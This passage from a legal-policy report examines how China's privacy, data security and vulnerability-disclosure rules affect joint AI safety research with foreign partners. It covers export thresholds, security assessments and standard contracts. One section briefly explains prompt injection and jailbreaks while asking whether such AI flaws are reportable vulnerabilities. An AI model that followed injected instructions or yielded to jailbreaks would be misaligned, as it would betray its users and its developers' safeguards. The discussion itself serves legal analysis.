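The phrase "impossible to restore" creates another difficulty, because the chatbot company normally keeps the original conversations with the users' account details. Anyone with access to that database could search for an exact sentence from the research dataset and find the account behind it. On a strict reading, word-for-word logs would not be anonymous while the company kept the originals, however carefully the researchers removed names. On a milder reading, only what the foreign recipient could realistically do would matter. The GDPR's preamble takes a similar approach and counts only the means someone is reasonably likely to use,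 but the Chinese definition includes no such limit.

Some research materials pass even the strict test. Totals and percentages can be safe if the groups behind them are large enough. A team in China can also write new prompts that test the same weakness as the real conversations without copying their wording or personal details. However, safeguards sometimes fail because of a particular misspelling or turn of phrase, and rewriting may remove the feature that caused the failure. The Chinese group has to do this work before the foreign group sees anything, because sending raw logs abroad for cleaning is already an outbound transfer.

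### Ordinary, important and core data

The National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise (Article 3). Every prompt, score and laboratory notebook in a joint project is therefore data under this law, even after anonymisation.

Article 21 grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak or misuse would cause. It names two protected classes, important data and core data. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives and major public interests. Everything else is ordinary data. The law does not name this class and sets only general duties for it, such as security management and staff training (Article 27).

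The article requires important data to be listed in separate catalogues. A national coordination body must work with the ministries to draw up one catalogue, and regions and departments must prepare detailed ones for their own fields. When the law took effect, most fields had no public catalogue, so a university that knew its duties towards important data might still not know whether it held any.

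A holder of important data must name the people and the office responsible for its security (Article 27). It must also assess the risks regularly and send the reports to the authorities (Article 30). Under Article 31, operators of critical infrastructure follow the Cybersecurity Law when they export important data, and all other exporters, including universities, follow measures that the CAC writes with other departments. Those measures came into force a year after the Data Security Law.

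Two broader powers could also affect a project. The government can review any handling of data that may affect national security, and its decision is final (Article 24). It can also retaliate against countries that discriminate against China in investment or trade related to data (Article 26), so a project's legal position could worsen because of a dispute unrelated to its research. However, Article 11 commits the state to promoting the safe and free flow of data across borders. This policy statement gives researchers no right to export anything, but it supports reading the restrictions as exceptions for particular data.

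### Courts and police on both sides

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same ban for personal information, but Article 36 is much wider because it covers any data stored in China. If an American court ordered a Chinese university to hand over the test results behind a joint paper, the university would need permission even if the results were only scores on invented prompts.

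The ban does not mention research partners, so it does not stop the university from sending the same table to a co-author. As worded, it also does not cover a copy that the co-author already holds lawfully in California, because that copy is not stored in China. The co-author would have to obey the court, although the contract under which the data left China might require notice first.

It is less clear which foreign bodies count as "law enforcement". The term clearly covers police forces and prosecutors, but not a government laboratory that tests AI models and has no power to punish anyone. Regulators are harder to classify. Several American states now require AI developers to report serious safety incidents, and some of the evidence for such a report might be stored on a Chinese partner's server. A cautious Chinese university would ask for approval before sending that evidence directly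 to a state regulator, and approval might well take longer than the reporting deadline allows.

Chinese police and state security bodies can demand data held in the country for national security or a criminal investigation. They must go through strict approval procedures, but the holder then has to cooperate (Article 35) and faces a fine if it refuses (Article 48). This also applies to material that foreign groups send to China. If a British laboratory stores a set of dangerous prompts in Beijing, Chinese investigators can demand it under these rules, whatever the laboratory has agreed with its Chinese partner.

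The main fines that could arise from a joint project differ widely:

| Breach | Organisation (yuan) | Responsible individual (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy law, after refusing to correct the breach (Article 66) | up to 1 million | 10,000–100,000 |
| Privacy law, grave cases (Article 66) | up to 50 million or 5% of annual revenue | 100,000–1 million |
| Exporting important data unlawfully (Article 46) | 100,000–1 million | 10,000–100,000 |
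| The same, serious cases | 1–10 million | 100,000–1 million |
| Giving data to a foreign court or police force (Article 48) | 100,000–1 million | 10,000–100,000 |
| The same, with serious consequences | 1–5 million | 50,000–500,000 |
| Breaking the core data rules and endangering the state's interests (Article 45) | 2–10 million | none stated |

The largest figure, 5% of revenue, looks designed for internet companies. The last column probably matters more to a professor, since the person directly responsible for a breach could well be the one who led the project. People whose information is misused can also sue, and a handler who has caused harm must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 69 of the privacy law).

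### Reporting software flaws to the state

Neither data law was written with software flaws in mind, although an unpublished report about a flaw is a kind of data. In July 2021, the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry published a separate set of rules for such reports. The rules build on the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), which legislators passed in 2016 and last amended in October 2025.

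In *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评*, Duan and Xie (段 and 解, 2021), of the law firm Han Kun, sort the duties by who bears them. A provider of hardware or software that learns of a flaw in its product must check it, arrange a fix and report it within two days to a platform run by the industry ministry. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places the two-day duty in Article 7(2). Organisations that run networks must fix flaws in their own systems. People who look for, collect or publish flaws face a longer list of prohibitions, and everyone else is only encouraged to report what they find.

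Experts disagree about who the two-day duty applies to. Duan and Xie list it only for providers. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners, applies it to network operators as well. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, extend it to flaws in products that a company merely uses. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) interpreted it most broadly, writing in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

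Schneier's version is hard to reconcile with rules that only encourage outsiders to report, but official expectations may go beyond the text. Cary and Del Rosso note that regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud in December 2021 because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool that Alibaba did not make. The suspension was not a fine under the rules, so it doesn't prove that a finder has a legal duty to report, but it suggests that a large Chinese institution takes a risk by telling only the maker.

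The disagreement affects universities because they run networks. If a Chinese group found a flaw in software on its own servers, it would have to report the flaw within two days under the reading in Chambers, but not under Duan and Xie's.

### What a finder may tell a foreign co-author

Article 9(7) matters most to a joint team. It bars people who find or collect flaws from giving undisclosed vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. For example, a doctoral student in Shanghai might discover that a popular program for running AI models lets strangers read files on the server. The student may tell the program's makers in Berlin at once but may not tell a co-author in London until the flaw is public.

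The rules still let researchers warn manufacturers abroad, so Schneier saw little harm in them and argued that they block only the trade in cyber weapons. But they also stop researchers from sharing an unpublished flaw with a colleague abroad who does not work for the maker. Scientists share such flaws so that a colleague can repeat the test, judge how serious the flaw is or check whether another program has it. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the ban might also rule out hacking contests such as Pwn2Own, where researchers demonstrate new flaws for prizes. Cary and Del Rosso report that in 2017 the police ministry had already barred Chinese experts from travelling to such contests.

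Under the exception for makers, a Chinese researcher can share everything about a product's flaws with a foreign co-author who works for the company that developed it. A university in Shanghai could therefore work on an American developer's software more freely with that developer than with an independent safety institute.

Article 9(7) does not stop a researcher in London from telling a colleague in Shanghai about a flaw, though the London researcher may have reasons to wait. If a Chinese company learns of a flaw in its own product, it must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, possibly before a fix exists.

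Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry passes reports to the police ministry and to the national computer emergency team, whose database is open to a group of partner organisations. These include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company with military contracts. Someone who learns of a flaw before a fix exists can use it to break into other people's systems. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data. There is stronger evidence for where the reports go than for how the recipients use them.

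The rules also limit publication, as Duan and Xie explain in detail. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker offers a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must discuss it with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which evaluate the case before publication. They must publish protective measures together with the flaw and may not exaggerate the danger. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish at all. The rules make no exception for conference deadlines, so a paper on a flaw can miss a year's conference if the maker is slow to offer a fix.

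The rules on tools can be read in more than one way. According to Cary and Del Rosso, researchers may not publish proof-of-concept code, the short programs that demonstrate how a flaw works. Duan and Xie describe a narrower ban on tools made specifically for using flaws to endanger network security. Under that wording, one could reasonably argue that a program for checking one's own systems is allowed, though many such programs would be just as useful to an attacker.

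A researcher who breaks these rules first receives a warning and an order to correct the breach. An organisation that refuses to comply, or whose breach is serious, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the people responsible face fines of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. The authorities can also close a website or revoke a licence. These fines are small compared with those in the data laws, but a university is likely to take an order from the police ministry seriously.

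### Whether a flaw in an AI system counts

The rules apply to flaws in "network products", which include hardware and software, but they do not define "vulnerability" or mention AI. AI safety researchers look for faults in several layers of a system, from ordinary code to the model's learned behaviour. The case for applying the rules is weaker for faults closer to learned behaviour.

The vulnerability rules apply most easily to frameworks, the software developers use to build and run AI models. A mistake that lets a stranger run commands on the server is the same kind of flaw in an AI framework as in an email program. The rules may cover free frameworks too, although volunteers who give code away are arguably not providers of a product. In the Log4j case, regulators expected a report about a free tool that volunteers maintain.

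Agents are programs in which a model acts through other software, for instance by opening files or sending messages. Many of their flaws are ordinary coding errors, but prompt injection can work even when the code runs as intended. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text. As with a conventional flaw, the attacker gains access that the owner never granted.

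The Chinese security industry already counts prompt injection as a vulnerability. 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026) carries publicity from the security company 360 about its own flaw-finding agent. 360 says the agent found 23 flaws in the agent framework OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, and 13 more in Flowise, a platform for building AI applications. The listed types of flaw include prompt injection, remote command execution and bypassed logins. 360 also says regulators had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws the agent had found in all kinds of software. This shows that flaws discovered by AI are entering the official system, but 360 does not say whether any of the 105 was a prompt injection.

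The industry ministry is also starting to regulate agents as part of products. On 6 November 2026 it issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. Xinhua reports that the ministry will refine the testing these devices undergo before they can connect to telecommunications networks, and will strengthen control over agents' permissions, data security and execution of tasks. If an agent is covered by a phone's network approval, it is hard to deny that the agent is part of a network product. The case for calling an agent part of a network product is weaker when the agent is an experimental one on a university server, because nobody sells it and it needs no such approval.

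The hardest case is a flaw in a model's safety training, the stage at which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. Users get around this training with "jailbreaks", prompts that make the model answer anyway. There is a reasonable argument for treating a jailbreak as a vulnerability, because the model is part of a software product that people use over a network, the jailbreak defeats a protection the maker built in, and the maker can respond by retraining the model or filtering requests. Publishing a jailbreak early can also help attackers, which is the danger the 2021 rules address.

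The arguments against treating jailbreaks as software vulnerabilities seem stronger. Cary and Del Rosso describe software vulnerabilities as flaws in code that attackers can exploit, but a jailbreak doesn't rely on a faulty line of code. It may work in 30 attempts out of 100 and stop working after a small change of wording. Under the rules, researchers may publish once the maker has supplied a fix. Developers can make a given jailbreak less effective but rarely eliminate the whole class, so a strict application could delay publication indefinitely. The two-day reporting duty would be equally awkward, since a single automated test can produce thousands of successful prompts.

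The wording of the surrounding laws is also compatible with this narrower view. Article 29 of the Data Security Law refers to "defects, bugs, or other risks", and Chambers quotes the Cybersecurity Law on "security defects or vulnerabilities". A model that gives harmful advice could be defective or risky, and subject to other safety rules, without having a vulnerability as the 2021 rules use the term.

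New standards may eventually settle the point. The industry ministry sought comments on a plan for them, according to a business data company's account reposted in DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026). The planned standards cover AI safety governance, the interfaces that agents use, and security requirements for applications of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. They were still proposals in October 2026, and the account does not indicate whether any of them will define an AI vulnerability.

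As the rules are now written, the most defensible test of whether they apply is what the attacker gains. They probably do not apply if a prompt only makes a chatbot write something it should have refused. If the same prompt makes an agent open private files or run commands, they probably do, and a Chinese researcher should tell the agent's maker before telling a foreign co-author. Overall scores are safer to share than working attacks. A co-author who is told only that an agent failed 40 of 200 tests can analyse that result without learning how to repeat the failures, but cannot check it until the maker has fixed the agent.

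## 2022 to 2023: security assessments, standard contracts and the first effects on research

The privacy law named three routes for sending personal information abroad in November 2021, but for the next ten months exporters could not complete any of them. The CAC opened the most demanding route, the security assessment, on 1 September 2022, and the standard contract for smaller exports on 1 June 2023. For the nine months between, a university that wanted to share 50 interviews with a partner abroad had almost no procedure to follow, although an airline with millions of passenger records did. GALA's *First Cases of Security Assessment Approval for Outbound Data Transfers in China*, a lawyers' note from before the contract's final text came out, described both the contract and certification as unfinished.

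### Who needed a security assessment

Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures*, translated the measures in full. Under Article 4, an organisation had to apply for an assessment if it met any of these conditions:

- It exported important data, in any amount.
- It operated critical information infrastructure and exported any personal information.
- It handled the personal information of more than 1 million people and exported any personal information.
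- Counting from 1 January of the previous year, its exports of personal information had covered over 100,000 people, or over 10,000 if the information was sensitive.

The CAC could also add other cases. These thresholds applied until the provisions of March 2024 raised them.

The thresholds were based on the number of people whose data the whole organisation had sent abroad, not the number of files. A computer science department with 200 volunteers could therefore need an assessment because of another department's earlier exports. Exports were counted from the start of the previous year, so a university checking its total in December 2022 had to go back almost two years, while one checking in January 2023 had to go back only to the start of 2022.

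The 1 million threshold mattered most for research on chatbots. A company with 2 million users needed an assessment to send even ten users' conversations to a foreign laboratory, whereas a university that collected ten similar conversations from its own volunteers normally didn't. The company could instead give its logs to the university to export, but this was risky because the CAC forbade exporters to split up data to avoid the assessment and might well have seen the university as a way round the rule.

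### From self-assessment to decision

The exporter first assessed the risks itself. It had to explain why the transfer was lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data was, what could go wrong during and after the transfer, and whether the foreign recipient could protect the data. Dacheng's *First Cases of Data Transfer Security* (2023), an article by a Chinese law firm, notes that the exporter had to finish the assessment within the three months before it applied. If the facts changed significantly in the meantime, the exporter had to redo it.

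The application also included a draft agreement with the recipient. The agreement had to state where and for how long the recipient would store the data, and what would happen to it afterwards. It had to limit onward sharing and set out what the recipient would do if its country's law changed. The foreign group therefore had to negotiate a detailed agreement before knowing whether the data could leave China.

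*2023年数据出境合规年鉴* (原, 邢 and colleagues, 2024), a yearbook on data exports published by the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch, reproduces the CAC's instructions for the form. Applicants had to give the connection's bandwidth and provider, and the physical location and IP addresses of the data centres at both ends. Few professors would know these details, so the computing departments of both universities would have to help.

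The application then went through two levels of government:

| Stage | Who acted | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the file was complete | Provincial office of the CAC | 5 working days |
| Decision whether to accept the application | CAC in Beijing | 7 working days |
| Assessment, with ministries and specialist bodies | CAC in Beijing | 45 working days, extendable |
| Request for a second review | Exporter | 15 working days after the result |

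The limits for the three government stages add up to 57 working days, or about eleven and a half weeks. Mondaq's *China Unveils Two Approved Outbound Data Transfer Cases* says the process took much longer in practice. The CAC could extend its review of a complicated case, and the measures did not limit the extension. The result of a second review was final.

In the assessment, officials judged the recipient's country as well as the recipient. Article 8 required them to consider that country's data laws and cybersecurity environment, which a foreign research group cannot change. They also considered whether the transfer was necessary, which 原 and colleagues identify as the hardest point to prove. If the argument was weak, officials could reject the whole application or only some of its data fields. The CAC approved more than 300 individual data items for the carmaker Beijing Hyundai. A safety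 project could presumably also have been approved item by item, with permission to send users' ages and a model's scores but not the conversations themselves.

An approval lasted two years. Exporters that wanted to continue had to reapply 60 working days before it expired, so a three-year research grant would normally need two assessments. They also had to reapply if a change in the purpose, method or type of data affected security, or if they wanted to keep the data abroad for longer. These rules suited a company that sends the same payroll file every month better than a research team, whose plans often change. A team with approval to count harmful requests in chat logs might decide six months later to train a detector on them, and this new purpose could require another application.

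### The Amsterdam project

On 18 January 2023 the CAC's Beijing office announced China's first approval. It went to a joint research project between Beijing Friendship Hospital, part of Capital Medical University, and the university medical centre in Amsterdam, according to Global Times' *China's first case of data export security assessment for data export approved* (2023). Caixin Global's *Cancer Collaboration Becomes First Overseas Data Transfer Approved Under New Regime* (2023) describes the project as a study of cancer treatment, and GALA adds that it was clinical research in colorectal medicine at several hospitals.

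Greenberg Traurig's *China on the Move in Life Sciences* gives the fullest account, drawing on the hospital's own description. The two institutions jointly led the study, which had 170 subjects and concerned a type of resection, the surgical removal of tissue. Before applying, the hospital examined how the export related to the study's expected results and to China's separate rules on human genetic material. It concluded that the transfer was necessary and had scientific value. It also wrote its own rules for exporting data and set up an internal review.

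Dacheng notes that the Beijing office did not disclose the type or quantity of the data sent to Amsterdam. Greenberg Traurig assumes that the transfer consisted of clinical records, which fits a surgical study, but it is unclear from the announcement whether it included scans or genetic data.

Greenberg Traurig offers several explanations for why a study of 170 people needed a national security assessment. The hospital may have handled the records of more than 1 million people, or the government may regard it as critical infrastructure. The study's records may also have been important data, a term the hospital used in its announcement. Dacheng thinks this last explanation is likely. If it is correct, an AI team that tests a medical chatbot on 170 real patients could face the same procedure, however small its university. But the hospital's size seems enough to explain the assessment, and the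 announcement leaves the reason unclear.

The approval came four and a half months after the measures took effect. Neither Caixin Global nor Global Times gives the application date, so the review may have taken much less time. The hospital may also have begun preparing before September.

The hospital also had more help than most applicants could expect. Global Times reports that the Beijing office was promoting pilot cases and had guided 16 organisations through their formal applications. Greenberg Traurig believes that the National Health Commission, which supervises the hospital, also advised it. The second approval went to Air China, and GALA points out that both successful applicants had ties to the state. The case shows that the CAC would let patient data leave for foreign research, but it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary university department would have waited.

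### How many applications succeeded

Early approvals were rare. Dacheng calculated that only two of Beijing's first formal applicants, or 12.5%, had passed. A month later, the law firm Seyfarth reported that the number of applications had tripled but there were still only two approvals. 原 and colleagues found even lower rates in Shanghai and Guangdong. The figures Wang reported for Beijing for January 2024 were considerably different from the early ones.

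| Date | Place | Formal applications | Approvals announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2023 | Beijing | 16 | 2 |
| 22 February 2023 | Beijing | 48 | 2 |
| 19 June 2023 | Guangdong | more than 220 | 3 |
| 26 July 2023 | Shanghai | nearly 600 | 3 |
| 9 January 2024 | Beijing | 117 | 39 |

The low figures compare approvals with all applications, including those still under review, and the authorities did not announce every approval, so they do not show that the CAC refused nearly all applicants. Most problems arose before the assessment itself, because few applicants submitted complete files at the first attempt. In Guangdong, only 44 of the more than 220 files passed the completeness check. Applicants with complete files had a good chance of approval. In Beijing, the CAC had accepted 45 applications by January 2024 and approved 39 of them.

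原 and colleagues list 31 approvals that were public by November 2023 and describe only the hospital's as a research collaboration. Most of the others went to airlines, carmakers, technology firms and retailers. They add that many people had expected a series of approvals for other hospitals after the Amsterdam case, but this did not happen. Some universities may have received approvals without publicity, and others may have decided not to apply.

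The government seemed aware that research needed easier treatment. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region, 27 Jan. 2023* (2023), a newsletter for privacy professionals, discusses a circular from that month suggesting that research and development data might get a quicker or more flexible assessment. It was unclear at the time whether the CAC would create a fast track.

### The standard contract

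Most joint AI safety projects would have been too small to require the assessment and would have needed the standard contract instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the final text of the contract in February 2023 as an attachment to its *Measures for the Standard Contract for Outbound Transfer of Personal Information* (2023). Exporters could use the contract only if they stayed below all the numerical thresholds for the assessment and did not operate critical infrastructure. The contract did not cover important data, which always needed the assessment.

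The 2023 measures did not exempt transfers of only a few people's data. A Chinese university that wanted to send a London group the chat logs of 20 volunteers needed the same contract as a company sending the records of 90,000 customers, even if the volunteers had consented.

The exporter again began with an assessment, this time the impact assessment that the privacy law requires. In the report, for which 原 and colleagues reproduce the official template, the exporter had to describe its ownership and investments, the systems that held the data, and how the recipient would handle the data at every stage. It also had to consider whether the law in the recipient's country might prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. Much of this information could come only from the foreign group.

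The two parties then signed the contract. Jones Day's *China Finalizes Measures on the Standard Contract for Cross-Border Transfers of Personal* (2023) points out that they had to use the official template, and 原 and colleagues advise against changing its wording. A foreign university's lawyers could therefore negotiate little except the appendix that describes the transfer. That appendix deserves care in a research project because it fixes what data the foreign group will receive and how the group may use the data.

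The transfer could start once the contract took effect. Within ten working days of that date, the exporter had to file the contract and the assessment report with the provincial office of the CAC, which had 15 working days to check them and could pass or fail the filing. A university could therefore send the logs on the first day, within the rules, and learn five weeks later that its filing had failed, so a cautious university would wait for the result before sending anything.

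If the office asked for more material, the exporter had ten working days to supply it. The contract had no fixed period of validity and lasted as long as the parties agreed, but the exporter had to reassess the risks and amend or replace it if the purpose, the type of data or the place of storage changed. Moving an AI project's logs from a university server in London to a commercial cloud in Ireland would trigger this requirement. Organisations that were already exporting data had until 1 December 2023 to comply, according to Mondaq's *China Publishes Measures on Standard Contract for Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information*.

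The standard contract was faster than the security assessment, at least for its first users. Digital Policy Alert's *Approved Beijing First Standard Contract for Exporting Personal Information* records an approval on 28 June 2023, less than four weeks after the measures took effect. The contract covered credit information that a Beijing company was sending to Hong Kong. As with the hospital, the first case may have received special attention.

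Certification was of little help to universities at this stage. 原 and colleagues write that it covered foreign organisations that fall directly under the privacy law because they serve or analyse people in China, and transfers between companies in the same group. Two independent universities sharing data with each other fitted neither case.

### Academic databases and the Counter-Espionage Law

The new rules also affected material that Chinese institutions had already published. In March 2023 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, told libraries abroad that from 1 April it would suspend access to several collections, including master's and doctoral theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data. CNKI's notice cited the security assessment measures. Foreign subscribers kept access to its journals.

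The data-export rule applied to theses that anyone in China could read, but the government had reasons for concern about the collection as a whole. When it opened a cybersecurity review of CNKI in June 2022, it said the company held large amounts of personal information and important data, as well as sensitive information about major projects and key technologies. A searchable collection of thousands of theses shows which laboratories work on a subject such as computer vision for drones and how far they have got, even though a single thesis may reveal little.

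The suspension probably harmed technical AI safety work less than research on China. Chinese machine learning researchers publish much of their best work in English, at international conferences or as preprints, none of which dep~ends on CNKI. A foreign scholar who studies how Chinese universities teach AI safety, or how local governments use chatbots, would miss the theses and yearbooks much more.

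In September 2023 the CAC fined CNKI 50 million yuan, equal to the fixed maximum in the privacy law. Times Higher Education's *European institutions concerned by Chinese data protection rules* (2023) presents the fine as a sign that the regulator was willing to clamp down on academic links. That is a stretch, because the offence was illegal handling of personal information, and the CAC could have fined CNKI for that even if it had no foreign readers.

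The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force from 1 July 2023, also worried researchers because it broadened the definition of espionage. The 2014 law defined spying in terms of state secrets and intelligence. The revision added other documents, data and materials related to national security and interests. Stealing, seeking, buying or illegally providing such material can now count as espionage, even if the foreign party is not an intelligence agency.

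In a joint project, a Chinese professor who shares data after a proper assessment or under a filed contract has a good argument that the data was not provided "illegally". But that word applies to providing data, not to seeking it, and a foreign researcher who asks for data may be "seeking" it. Under this wording, an interview study in which a visitor asks engineers how their company tests models for dangerous abilities would feel riskier than a study of invented prompts. Greenberg Traurig knew of no enforcement case that explicitly tied an export of medical data to a national security risk, so the fear came from the wording rather than from prosecutions of research partners.

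### How researchers and funders reacted

The journal *Nature* reported on the new rules in May 2023. Researchers told the journal that the rules and the uncertainty about them were discouraging collaboration with scientists in China, according to a summary by the Indian news agency ANI, *China's restrictions on flow of academic data sparks concerns among researchers globally* (2023). Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, reported from the same article that Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, saw the rules as a problem for researchers abroad who depend on data or colleagues in China.

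German institutions voiced similar concerns that September. A spokeswoman for the German Research Foundation, the country's main public research funder, told Times Higher Education that German organisations with a presence in China felt the red tape strongly and were worried about the data rules. The magazine also understood that the Max Planck Society, which runs 85 research institutes, was hiring a law firm to advise its scientists on the privacy law. It mentioned some difficulties that the data rules did not cause, such as the unclear legal status of European research offices in China.

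This evidence is thin. Times Higher Education quotes two people, the spokeswoman and Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, and gives no number of delayed or abandoned projects. ANI refers to "researchers" without saying how many the journal had asked. People who have had trouble with a rule are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so a few interviews can show what kinds of problem existed but not how common they were.

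Much of the evidence also comes from medicine and genetics. The *Nature* article covered academic and health data and limits on exporting gene-editing technology, and the only research project known to have passed an assessment was clinical. Those fields faced extra requirements. For example, under rules issued in May 2023, the science ministry had to review the security risks before a Chinese institution gave foreigners genome sequences from more than 500 people. An AI project with chat logs doesn't need that review. However, a hospital can list the fields in a patient record fairly precisely, while nobody knows in advance what chatbot users will reveal about themselves.

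No source from this period reports what AI safety researchers experienced. Liu's (2023) handout for American compliance staff, *Unraveling Current U.S. and Foreign Legislation Affecting International Research*, says that the privacy law will typically apply to research on human subjects, which would include studies of chatbot users and annotators.

Official and university guidance gave researchers little practical help. In 2021, Kaffenberger and Morgenstern had warned European research bodies to establish what data a project would handle and where it would be stored, but they wrote before any export procedure existed. In Britain, Loughborough University's *Data collecting in China* tells researchers to contact the CAC about exports, but its author could find no practical information on how to do so and recommends having a local contact. The CAC and its provincial offices did publish instructions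 on their websites, in Chinese. A Chinese partner with an administrator willing to work through these instructions was therefore probably more useful to a foreign group than any guide in English.

### Whether experience with European law helped

Some observers thought that European institutions could cope. Arcesati told Times Higher Education that they had an advantage because they had already built compliance procedures for the GDPR and learned which questions to ask. The drafters of the Chinese privacy law had studied the GDPR closely, and the standard contract resembles its European counterpart. The China-Britain Business Council's *China's Data Protection Laws* (2022), a guide for British universities, likewise calls knowledge of the GDPR a useful but insufficient starting point. This advice is sensible, although the council exists to promote business with China and could be expected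 to be optimistic.

The argument holds up well for the standard contract. A European university that regularly sends personal data to the United States already has staff who write risk assessments and check foreign law, and they would recognise most of the Chinese forms. The main difference is that the Chinese exporter must file its contract with a government office, which the GDPR does not require for the European version.

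Voss and Pernot-Leplay, two specialists in data law, describe the security assessment as peculiar to China, with no equivalent in the European Union or the United States. The authorities weigh national security and economic stability along with privacy, and vague terms leave them wide discretion. In *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfer Policies*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) similarly find that Chinese and EU definitions are quite alike but that the Chinese transfer rules are stricter, because Chinese law puts national interests first. A good data protection officer can show that a university in Munich stores data safely, but not that the CAC should trust Germany.

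European readers could also get the Chinese thresholds wrong. Times Higher Education reported that an institution needed an assessment if it held sensitive information on 10,000 citizens. In fact, the measures counted only people whose sensitive information the institution had sent abroad. A university that relied on the magazine might have dropped a project that needed only a standard contract.

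Businesses complained at least as much as universities. The Wire China's *Beijing Hits Pause on Data Decoupling* (2023) describes travel agencies that struggled to send hotel bookings abroad and foreign insurers that could not get health data to calculate premiums. On 28 September 2023, four days after the Times Higher Education article, the CAC published a draft that would exempt many of these routine transfers from all three procedures. It would also have exempted anyone who expected to export the personal information of fewer than 10,000 people in a year, which would have covered the 20 volunteers' chat logs.

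## 2024 to 2025: the exemption for academic cooperation and the meaning of important data

The CAC finalised its September 2023 draft rules on 22 March 2024, and they took effect the same day. WilmerHale's *China Finalizes Rules to Ease Data Export Compliance Burden* (2024) notes that the title changed from "Regulation and Promotion" of data flows to "Promotion and Regulation", which the law firm saw as at least a nominal shift towards letting data move.

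The final text raised the draft's limit from 10,000 people a year to 100,000, but it was less generous to small research projects in one respect because it excluded sensitive personal information. Exporting the chat logs of 20 volunteers therefore still requires a contract or certification if even one of them mentions an illness.

### The exemption for academic cooperation

Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) creates an exemption for data from international trade, cross-border transport, academic cooperation, and multinational manufacturing and marketing. Such data can leave China without a security assessment, standard contract or certification if it contains no personal information or important data. The English translation mentions only data "generated" in these activities. The Chinese text, which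 the bank SMBC reprinted, also covers data collected in them, so both the material a team gathers for a project and the project's results qualify.

The exemption in Article 3 gives researchers less than its name suggests, and is mainly useful as a rule that a professor can show to a hesitant administrator. The 2022 measures required an assessment only for important data and some personal information, and the standard contract and certification have only ever applied to personal information. A table of scores on invented prompts therefore needed none of these procedures even before March 2024.

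The exemption does not define "academic cooperation", so a project with a foreign company's laboratory may or may not qualify. This matters little, because data that is neither personal nor important can leave China anyway, as the CAC confirmed in its answers of April 2025.

Article 4 covers personal information that an organisation collected abroad, processed in China and sends out again. Suppose a London group sends interviews with British volunteers to Beijing, where annotators mark the harmful passages. The interviews can go back without any procedure, provided nobody has added personal information or important data from China. But if each label carries a code for its annotator, the file arguably contains Chinese personal information and loses the exemption. The team could remove the codes, but it could not then study how annotators disagree.

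Article 5 also has exemptions for emergencies, staff management and contracts with the person concerned. A foreign partner that pays Chinese annotators directly could argue that it needs their bank details to perform a contract, and the contract exemption covers sensitive information such as this. The exemption would not cover research volunteers' conversations, because a consent form is not normally a contract that requires someone in London to read those conversations.

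### The thresholds now in force

Outside these exemptions, the procedure depends on how many people's information an organisation exports and how sensitive that information is. Chambers' 2026 guide lists the 2024 exemptions and thresholds as current.

| What the organisation has sent abroad since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
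| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Any personal information, if the exporter operates critical infrastructure | Security assessment |

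The count now starts on 1 January of the current year instead of the previous year. It includes each person only once and excludes people whose information went abroad under another exemption. For instance, Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* explains that a company need not count employees whose records it exports for staff management.

Suppose a university exports non-sensitive information on 70,000 people in March and 50,000 in October. If 25,000 people appear in both exports, the total is 95,000 and the university needs no procedure. If only 10,000 appear in both, the total is 110,000 and it needs a contract or certification. Few universities keep the central record needed to calculate this total.

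Another department's exports could also subject a small research group to a national review, because the limits apply to the university's total. According to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), the CAC explained in early 2026 that exporters using contracts or certification must apply for a security assessment once they have exported personal information on more than 1 million people since 1 January, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. The assessment then also covers the personal information they have been sending under contracts or certification.

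Chatbot companies gained more from the 2024 provisions, which stopped requiring an assessment from every exporter that handled the information of more than 1 million people, however little it exported. A company with 2 million users can now send ten users' conversations abroad under a standard contract, or without any procedure if they contain nothing sensitive. This may be the most useful change for safety researchers. An assessment result also now lasts three years instead of two, which suits the length of many research grants.

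### Certification as an alternative to the contract

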